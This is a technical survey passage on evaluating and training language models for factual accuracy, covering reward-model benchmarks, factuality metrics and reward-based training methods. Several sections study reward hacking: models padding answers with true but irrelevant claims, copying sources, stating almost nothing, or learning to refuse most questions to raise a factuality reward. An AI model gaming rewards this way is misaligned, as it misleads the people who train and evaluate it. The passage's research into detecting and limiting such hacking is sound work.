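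This experiment shows that a passage can support an answer without the system having relied on it, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in systems that read the passages before answering. Those systems may also cite one passage for a fact they took from another or learned in training.

It can also be unclear whether a model answered from a supplied document or from memory. Jacovi and colleagues took their documents from the internet and acknowledge that models may have been trained on them. The judges compare only the finished answer with the prompt, so a model that answers from memory passes if the document supports its answer.

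To test whether a model relies on its source, an evaluator has to change the source and see whether the answer changes. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* removes the key information and counts a correct answer as a failure, and *FaithEval* similarly uses counterfactual documents. A reader who wants to verify one statement needs only a supporting citation. Reliance matters more to a company whose chatbot answers from its current price list, because a model that has memorized last year's prices will pass every support check until a price changes.

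## Testing reward models for factual accuracy

Citation checkers can compare an answer with its source, but most reward models receive only the prompt and the finished answer. These models can detect a false statement only if they learned the relevant fact in training. Even then, a well-written false answer can outscore a plainer accurate one if its style raises the score more than the error lowers it.

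### What a reward model learns from pairs

A standard reward model is a language model with a different last step. Instead of predicting the next word, it turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number, the reward r. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the better ("chosen") answer in a pair beats the other ("rejected") one:

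loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The formula doesn't measure factual accuracy. If the chosen answers in the data are usually more accurate but also longer and better formatted, the model can reduce its loss by scoring answers on any of these features, and length is easier to detect than a wrong date. If annotators preferred a confident falsehood because they didn't check it, training pushes the model to score the falsehood higher.

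A reward model's score doesn't show which feature of an answer mattered. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) describes a reward model that gave 1.23 to a short, accurate answer about mitochondria and −0.92 to a long, inaccurate one. These scores imply a 90% chance that the short answer is better, but its higher score could be due to its accuracy or its brevity. The researchers therefore trained small classifiers to predict specific qualities of an answer from reward models' internal representations. For four of the reward models, the classifiers chose the correct grade out of three 43.8% to 51.5% of the time for correctness and 60.5% to 66.6% of the time for verbosity. The mix of labels differs between the two tasks, so this is only rough evidence that the models represent length more clearly than accuracy.

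*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model scoring a fluent false statement above a true one. The model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66.

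### The factual part of RewardBench 2

The factual part of RewardBench 2 has 475 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Nine language models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, answered them, sometimes with an added instruction to make subtle factual errors. For each prompt, Malik and colleagues combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. They used several language models because reward models tend to give higher scores to text from the model they were built on. In a separate test on 977 prompts, reward models ranked text from their own base model higher than other reward models did.

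The table gives some of the 2025 results. Prompted judges either picked the best answer or rated each one from 1 to 10, and Malik and colleagues report whichever method worked better for each judge.

| Model | How it judges | Factuality | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | Language model as judge | 87.2 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward score | 84.6 | 84.1 |
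| Claude Opus 4 | Language model as judge | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model as judge | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Language model as judge | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model as judge | 67.4 | 77.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly stores more facts than a model with 8 billion parameters, so missing knowledge alone probably doesn't explain its lower score. A judge may also choose an inaccurate answer because it is more complete or better organized.

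Newer results in *Beyond Rubrics* suggest the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 69.1% on the factual questions with an ordinary prompt and 84.4% with written guidance on how to compare answers. The guidance consists of a procedure and general principles, so it is unlikely to have supplied many missing facts. When the model wrote a new list of criteria for each prompt, it scored 65.0%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the 2025 table, because the researchers used 100 of the items to develop the guidance and tested on the rest. The guidance may also reflect patterns specific to the benchmark's labels.

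Training data has a similarly large effect. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets. Training on the Tulu set gave a factuality score of 75.4%, compared with 62.5% for the Skywork set, although Skywork gave the higher average over all domains. The Tulu set is more than three times as large, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in the Tulu set and labelled the answers in RewardBench 2, so some of the difference may also come from matching GPT-4o's judgments rather than from judging facts more accurately.

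### From two answers to four

Leading reward models score above 90% on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs of answers. An item with four answers is harder to pass because the accurate answer has to beat three others. If a model is right on 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it passes about 73% (0.9³) of four-answer items.

The errors are not independent, because the same accurate answer appears in all three comparisons. If that answer gets an unusually low score, it may lose to several others. For example, random scoring picks the accurate answer in 50% of pairs, so independence would predict a four-way score of 0.5³, or 12.5%, but the actual score is 25%.

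A reward model with 90% accuracy on pairs could have a four-way score anywhere from 70%, if each failed item contains one lost comparison, to 90%, if each contains three. By the same reasoning, LMUnit's four-way score of 87.2% corresponds to between 87.2% and 95.7% accuracy on pairs.

The change of format explains only part of the drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 94.3% on RewardBench and 75.3% on RewardBench 2. If errors were independent, the new format alone would lower the score to about 84%, so much of the remaining drop probably comes from harder questions.

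### Labels from two language models

The main text of RewardBench 2 describes two independent judgements of each answer, but the appendix describes a weaker check. GPT-4o first marked each answer as accurate or inaccurate. After the researchers assembled the items, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four answers in each, and the researchers discarded any item where its choice disagreed with GPT-4o's label. This removed about 30% of the items. They also checked some examples by hand.

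Claude's choice confirms that one answer is better than the other three, but not that it has no errors or that the others all have errors. Some wrong labels will pass by chance. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items have the wrong answer marked as accurate, and Claude chooses at random on these. It will agree with 75 of the wrong labels. If it also agrees with 90% of the correct labels, 705 items will remain, and about 11% of them will have wrong labels. This percentage would be higher if both models made the same mistakes.

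Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments matched the label on every item kept in the benchmark, yet it scored only 73.3% when tested on the finished version. Much of the gap may be due to the test prompts, which told the model to pick the best answer or rate the answers rather than pick the most accurate one. Its judgments may also vary between runs.

Malik and colleagues compared natural errors, which models had made without being told to, with induced errors. Reward models found the natural errors harder to detect, so a test made only of induced errors can overstate a reward model's accuracy, as it can a metric's. Using only natural errors would have left too few items, so the final set contains both. The paper reports 213 natural and 269 induced items, a total of 482, which is seven more than the benchmark's 475. With this mix, a reward model that passed 95% of the induced items and 75% of the natural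 ones would score 86%, close to the best result in the table.

### Small errors in different styles

RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh a factual error. For its factual part, GPT-4o wrote correct answers to questions about world knowledge, then inserted errors using 23 examples as a guide. One example adds a nonexistent "middle cruciate ligament" to the human knee. Human annotators confirmed that each original answer was correct and that the altered version contained an error.

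Each answer is written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every correct version with every false one gives nine comparisons per question. The false answer has the more elaborate style in the three "hard" comparisons, the correct answer has it in the three "easy" ones, and the styles match in the three "normal" ones. The table gives the accuracy of five models on the factual part.

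| Model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 80.3 | 82.7 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 52.1 | 75.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 80.0 | 94.7 | 69.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 12.8 | 65.6 | 93.8 | 57.4 |
| SteerLM-70B | 68.9 | 60.5 | 41.4 | 56.6 |

RM-Mistral-7B failed 87% of the hard comparisons, where the false answer had the more elaborate style. SteerLM-70B has the opposite bias and does better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so a high hard score doesn't mean that a model ignores style. The normal score is the best measure of whether a model detects the error, but it is imperfect because the false detailed answers are about 16% longer on average than the correct ones.

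The number of factual questions is also unclear. The RM-Bench paper gives 183 in its text but 129 in its table of statistics, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) also gives 129. The published scores fit 183 questions. For example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's hard score of 33.88% equals 186 of 549 comparisons, but no whole number of comparisons gives that percentage with 129 questions. Scores from later studies that use the smaller set may not be comparable with those in the table.

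### What other benchmarks count as correct

Three other benchmarks test factual accuracy together with other skills. JudgeBench tests objective correctness instead of preference in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding (*AdaJudge* (2026)). PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one part based on human preferences and another, PPE Correctness, based on five existing language model benchmarks. RAG-RewardBench tests answers written from retrieved documents. The table compares a prompted language model and a trained reward model on all five benchmarks. The scores cover each complete benchmark, so they don't measure factual accuracy alone.

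| Benchmark | Which answer counts as better | GPT-4o | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Depends on the domain; for facts, the accurate one | 64.9 | 75.3 |
| RM-Bench | Depends on the domain; for facts, the one without the inserted error | 73.1 | 67.6 |
| JudgeBench | The correct answer to a difficult question | 59.8 | 66.5 |
| PPE Correctness | The one that is correct on the original benchmark | 67.1 | 61.9 |
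| RAG-RewardBench | The one that four LLM judges rated higher | 69.2 | 74.5 |

GPT-4o scores higher on two benchmarks and the reward model on three, so neither is better in general. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that even the best reward models score about 64% on JudgeBench, but a newer one with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reaches 73.4%, and 75.1% on PPE Correctness. Some PPE questions test knowledge, such as those from the exam collections MMLU and GPQA, while others test mathematics, programming or following instructions. Malik and colleagues also warn that developers use these same benchmarks to test finished models, so a reward model may have been developed on questions that later appear in the test.

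*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 24 language models and had four LLM judges rate them for qualities such as correctness, consistency with the documents and citation precision. It then formed 1,485 pairs of answers whose average ratings differed by one to two points. On a sample of 300 pairs, the labels correlated with human preferences at 0.84 overall and 0.78 for citations.

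Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B scored highest of the 45 models, at 78.3% overall. It chose the better answer in 85.9% of general helpfulness pairs but only 68.1% of citation pairs, which test whether a model can detect missing or excessive citations. The four models that had produced the labels scored only 59.5% to 69.2% when they compared the answers directly, so an average of four detailed ratings can evidently differ a lot from one model's choice between two answers.

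RAG-RewardBench also includes false documents, and the better answer is the one that gives the true fact despite them. *FaithEval* instead counts an answer as correct when it agrees with the counterfactual source. A reward model that always favours agreement with the document would do well under the second rule and badly under the first.

These benchmarks remain in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests on RewardBench 2, PPE, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But good results on general questions don't necessarily carry over to specialist ones. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,331 pairs of Chinese legal answers. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better answer in 91.8% of the pairs on legal knowledge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in the 2025 RewardBench 2 table, scored 68.3% on the same pairs.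 Access to a reference answer raised Claude's score on the whole benchmark from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%, so missing knowledge accounts for at least some of their mistakes.

### Does a higher score predict better selection?

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, write 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then picked one of the 16. They didn't use a stronger language model because it would have given so many correct answers that picking one was too easy.

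Across 113 reward models, average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers the models picked. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality had the highest correlation. However, the relationship was weaker for PopQA, a set of factual questions, than for most other tasks. The factuality score may therefore reflect a reward model's general quality as much as its knowledge of facts. The models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than it would be among the few models a developer would seriously consider.

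Jin and colleagues tested seven reward models on questions that require facts from several documents. They found a similar correlation, 0.80, between the models' scores on only the matching part of RAG-RewardBench and the gains from having each model choose among 32 answers.

### Does it predict better training?

Training is a harder test because the language model changes in response to the reward. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows five of the reward models. The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so their numbers can be compared only within a column.

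| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

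RewardBench 2 can identify very bad reward models, but it didn't help choose among the adequate ones. Nine reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Across these nine, the correlation between the reward model's score and the language model's average was about −0.26.

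Reward models from a different branch of the family did much worse in training. The three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and were the best at selecting answers, but PPO with them raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. This happened even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model. Malik and colleagues didn't test more distant families, because PPO is difficult when the reward model divides text into different tokens than the language model does. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the reward model itself.

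RM-Bench provides weaker evidence. Using four reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and PPO results on mathematics, coding and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. For the factual questions, they tested only for style bias, and found less of it in language models trained with reward models that had higher hard scores.

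Neither study tested whether training with a reward model that detects more factual errors makes a language model more truthful. Experiments that use a factuality metric as the reward come closer to testing this.

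## Using factuality scores as training rewards

A factuality metric can replace the reward model in training. For example, the reward can be the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Flaws in the metric do more damage in training than in a benchmark. A metric that accepts vague claims makes a benchmark score slightly too high, but a model trained on the same metric can raise its reward by writing more vague claims, which researchers call reward hacking.

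Researchers had already trained summarizers on question-based and NLI metrics. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to more open-ended writing in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a Llama model write several answers to each prompt, ranked them in pairs by FActScore and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. The trained model's error rate was 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the same pairwise loss as reward models, but replaces r with β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability), where β is a constant.

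### Five methods

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five later methods.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, also rank answers by their share of correct claims and train with DPO, but only for requests that need facts. They first fine-tune the model on its own answers to such requests because of a pilot result. Llama 2 7B had a FActScore of 39.1 on biographies, or 55.4 with a search tool. Training the plain model to prefer the search-assisted answers lowered its score to 23.5, probably because it learned to make claims its earlier training didn't support.

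*FactAlign* labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. For the small model Gemma 2B, it raised F1 at K = 100 from 61.7 to 86.5, mainly by increasing the claims per answer from 67 to 135. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A correct answer earns +2, a refusal +1 and a wrong answer −1. The model can also earn up to one point for supported facts in its reasoning, and it gains or loses a point for its format. On 300 SimpleQA questions, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. By these percentages, it got five questions right both before and after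 training. The reward for supported facts doesn't explain the improvement, since training with only that reward and the format reward left 80.7% of the answers wrong.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use a variant of GRPO with VeriScore in the reward, a method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, the reward is

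S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μw,

where w is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The main version sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. Averaged over six benchmarks, it raised the precision of Llama 3.1 8B from 45.0% to 68.1%.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu et al., 2026) samples six answers to each training question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and how consistently it answers. It adds this estimate to the prompt and trains the model with PPO. The reward is one point for a correct answer plus an amount between −2 and +2 that depends on the estimate. As published, the second part is the same for every answer to a given question, so it gives the model no reason to refuse instead of guessing.

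### Reproducing the published results

Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setting, as far as the released code and data allowed. No method reproduced completely.

| Method | Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1 at K = 100, retrained Gemma 2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
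| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH | Precision on known questions, gain from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these failures are only weak evidence against the methods. The researchers trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. They retrained FactAlign without the general preference data used in the original. The original paper also reported a slight loss without that data, and the released FactAlign model beat its base model by 2.7 points. For FLAME, the researchers had to replace the original reward models, which Lin and colleagues never released, and they used a newer judge for the win rate. They also left out FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers with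 retrieved passages and accounts for most of its published gain.

KnowRL's reproduced accuracy gain is misleading. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2% for its base model, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy still rose because the score leaves out refusals. The reward encourages refusal. Leaving aside the factuality and format terms, a correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 1, so refusing earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds. However, refusals stayed near 0.2% with the paper's learning rate and a first stage of supervised training, whereas four runs with other settings ended at 97% to 100%.

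### Five methods on one base model

The researchers then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all of TruthfulQA, about 490 biographies and about 250 factual requests from Alpaca-Fact. The table gives percentages, except for the number of claims.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, abstained | TruthfulQA, right | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision |
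|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 58.2 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 10.1 |

Amatya and colleagues found no significant overall gain for any method. They name two exceptions, both on biographies with irrelevant claims removed. FAITH had significantly higher precision, 37.2% against 28.3%, but its biographies were about three words long. FactGRPO's F1 at K = 20 was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model, but the gain was no longer significant at K = 23, which became the median number of claims when the researchers added another FactGRPO run to the pool.

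The biggest losses came from supervised training, before the reward stage. FactGRPO had already fallen to 23.6% on TruthfulQA after its supervised stage. FAITH's supervised stage, which uses short reference answers, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and it stayed at that length after PPO. In general, the reward stage changed the scores very little, so this comparison can't show what the same rewards would do in longer training. FLAME was also at an unusual disadvantage because its main principle is that a model should learn from its own answers, but here Llama 3.1 8B learned from answers by Llama 2 70B and by people. Each method had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary by chance.

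### How true but irrelevant claims raise the reward

The first term of FactGRPO's reward, S / (1 + T), resembles precision but favours longer answers. An answer with 4 of 5 claims supported scores 4/6, or 0.67, and one with 16 of 20 scores 16/21, or 0.76, although both have 80% precision. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims to the longer answer raises its score to 26/31, or 0.84.

The relevance term is meant to prevent this, but it is worth at most 0.1. In the example, the ten extra claims add about 0.08, so padding lowers the total reward if it makes the judge prefer the original model's answer. Padding raises the reward much more when the model knows little about the subject. An answer with 7 of 20 claims supported, close to the average precision on biographies, scores 0.33. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 0.55, a gain more than twice the loss from the relevance term.

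One FactGRPO model, trained without the relevance term, had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez. It explained what garden designers do, named some famous ones, and received a reward of 0.93 out of 1. When Amatya and colleagues restored the relevance term, the reward also rose with the number of irrelevant claims. But this doesn't prove that training made irrelevant claims more common. They appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers, which reached 46%.

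The original paper has better evidence that models learn to exploit the reward, because it compares full training runs with different reward terms. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the base model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
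| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training with the second reward gave the highest precision but the worst answers. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

Systems that answer from documents can take a different shortcut by copying sentences, which always agree with their source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models trained on rewards for consistency learn to copy, and that common defences shift the problem without solving it. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) ranks training summaries with several metrics instead of one, which should help with mistakes that only one metric makes, but copying would probably satisfy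 all of them. For answers from memory, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* rewards coverage of a checklist of relevant facts, so irrelevant claims can't improve that part of the score.

### Measurement choices larger than the gains

The differences between the five methods on long answers are small compared with the effects of the scoring procedure. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. The filter that removes irrelevant claims is also unreliable. People agreed with it on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so it probably lowers precision too much.

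How FactGRPO compares with the untrained model depends on the evidence used to check its claims. Its biographies were slightly less precise than the untrained model's when VeriScore searched the web, but significantly more precise when the same verifier used each person's Wikipedia article. For the short questions, replacing GPT-4o with an open judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, though FactGRPO and FAITH still did far worse than the untrained model. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact is 10.1% if responses without claims score zero, and 78.1% if the average excludes them.

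### Where factuality rewards helped

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on the same model, Qwen3-8B. The paper's own reward, Binary RAR, is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of wrong claims in long answers, the share of short questions answered wrongly, and the score on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge rates general helpfulness.

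| Reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

A second team, using another model, also found that a VeriScore reward greatly increases precision, so the small effect in the FactGRPO reproduction was probably due to its short training. Without a relevance term, the reward also made answers less helpful, as in the FactGRPO experiments. The model tended to write general statements that were easy to support.

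Binary RAR worked mostly by making the model leave out what it was unsure of. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had become better at judging when to answer but had not learned more facts.

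A model can still exploit an all-or-nothing reward by stating almost nothing, because such an answer contains no contradictions. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the trained model wrote very short, uninformative answers. The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark score fell by more than 10%, which may have helped preserve the AlpacaEval score.

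Neither FactGRPO nor Binary RAR had people check the trained models' answers. FactGRPO used a faster version of VeriScore for training and the original for testing, so a false claim that both versions accept would count as an improvement. Binary RAR used different models for training and testing, but both rely on retrieved text and an automatic verdict.

Using a more accurate judge during training can reduce the risk that a model exploits the judge's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one of two judges, and compared the rewards with the verdicts of a panel of stronger models. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts before training. Its rewards rose sharply during training, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B,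 which had agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts, the rewards and the panel's scores rose together.

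## Comparing results from different benchmarks

On LLM-AggreFact, the checkers Jev and Astra score about 79% balanced accuracy. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79% accuracy. These figures can't be compared, because a checker that guesses gets 50% on the first benchmark, while a language model that guesses gets close to 0% on the second. The table shows what each of the main benchmarks measures and how.

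| Benchmark | Object tested | Evidence | Unit judged | Source of labels or verdicts | Main statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Metric | News article | Summary | Crowd workers | Partial correlation |
| TRUE | Metric | Grounding text | Whole text | People, in eleven datasets | ROC AUC |
| LLM-AggreFact | Metric | Document | Claim, usually one sentence | People, in eleven datasets | Balanced accuracy |
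| ClearFacts | Metric | Document | Statement | People, corrected after a review | Macro F1 |
| BUMP | Metric | News article | Pair of summaries | Errors added by workers | Pairs ranked correctly; ROC AUC |
| SimpleQA Verified | Language model | Reference answer | Short answer | LLM judge | F1 |
| AA-Omniscience | Language model | Reference answer | Short answer | LLM judge | Right minus wrong answers |
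| FACTS Parametric | Language model | Reference answer | Short answer | LLM judge | Accuracy |
| FACTS Search | Language model with search | Reference answer | Short answer | LLM judge | Accuracy |
| FACTS Multimodal | Language model | Image and list of facts | Whole answer | LLM judge | Accuracy |
| FACTS Grounding | Language model | Supplied document | Whole answer | Two LLM judges | Accuracy |
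| FActScore | Language model | Wikipedia | Claim | People or a language model | Precision |
| LongFact with VeriScore | Language model | Web search results | Claim | LLM judge | F1 at K |
| ALCE | Language model with search | Cited passages | Sentence and citation | NLI model | Citation recall and precision |
| RewardBench 2 | Reward model | None | Four answers | Two language models | Accuracy |
| RM-Bench | Reward model | None | Pair of answers | Inserted errors, checked by people | Accuracy |

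Two scores are directly comparable if they come from the same row and the same version of the benchmark. Scores from different rows usually aren't, even if they have the same name. FActScore and VeriScore both report the precision of claims, but FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia and VeriScore checks them against the web. The same biographies usually score much lower against Wikipedia.

Whether a benchmark judges individual claims or whole answers can matter even more. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being supported. Its expected precision is 95%, but it has a 36% chance of passing a test like FACTS Grounding, which rejects an answer for one unsupported claim.

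SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric come closest to being comparable, because both check a short answer from memory against a reference answer. Google DeepMind reports that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, and from 63.2% to 76.4% on FACTS Parametric. The share of questions not answered correctly fell by a similar proportion on both, 39% and 36% respectively. But the two models score four to nine points higher on FACTS Parametric, so scores on the two benchmarks are not interchangeable.

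### How the share of errors changes a metric's score

Benchmarks for metrics differ widely in prevalence, the share of texts that contain an error. In *TRUE*, 89.8% of the MNBM summaries are inconsistent, compared with 18.4% of the SummEval summaries. If a metric caught 80% of the inconsistent summaries in each dataset and wrongly flagged 10% of the consistent ones, about 99% of the summaries it flagged in MNBM would be inconsistent, but only about 64% of those it flagged in SummEval.

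| | MNBM | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent summaries flagged | 1,796 | 236 |
| Consistent summaries flagged | 26 | 131 |
| Precision of the flags | 99% | 64% |
| F1 for the inconsistent class | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Macro F1 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Plain accuracy | 81% | 88% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The metric works equally well on both datasets, but precision and F1 are higher on MNBM, while macro F1 and plain accuracy are higher on SummEval. Balanced accuracy is the same on both. ROC AUC need not differ either, because it compares consistent texts with inconsistent ones, and adding more texts of either kind doesn't change the average result if they resemble the existing ones.

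If a metric catches a share s of the errors and wrongly flags a share f of the good texts, and a share p of all texts contain errors, its precision is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

A developer can use this formula to estimate precision on other data. If only 2% of a chatbot's answers contain errors, the metric in the example would have a precision of 14%, so about six out of seven alarms would be false. Converting a published precision or F1 in this way requires s and f, or enough information to calculate them.

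The formula assumes that s and f stay the same on the new data, but they often change. Tang and colleagues found that the best threshold was higher on average for CNN/DM summaries than for XSum summaries, whichever metric they used. XSum summaries reword their articles more, so even consistent ones get lower scores. A threshold chosen on CNN/DM would flag too many consistent XSum summaries.

Researchers also change the proportion of unsupported claims when they select items. Only 10% of the CNN/DM claims in LLM-AggreFact are unsupported, whereas Seo and colleagues drew equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims before correcting the labels for ClearFacts. They had already removed about 42% of the collected items as too vague to check and another 3% because the statement closely copied the document. A checker's scores on the two benchmarks can therefore differ even if every label in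 both is correct.

### How a judge's errors shrink the gaps between models

When a benchmark tests language models, the errors of the LLM judge affect the scores. FACTS Multimodal is a useful example because Cheng and colleagues publish detailed error rates for its judge. It has 1,522 questions about images, including photographs and charts. For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked the essential ones. The judge gives two verdicts:

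- **Coverage:** the answer includes the essential facts.
- **No contradiction:** nothing in the answer contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge.

An answer counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contains no contradictions. One question asks for a description of a mural that shows the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the H and I in yellow to spell "hi". A model's answer included all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white text inside the mural, when the signature is black text below the mural.

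Compared with human annotators, the judge accepted 82.3% of the answers without a contradiction and caught 78.3% of those with one. These two rates are its sensitivity and specificity, respectively. They determine how a model's true pass rate translates into the rate that the benchmark reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

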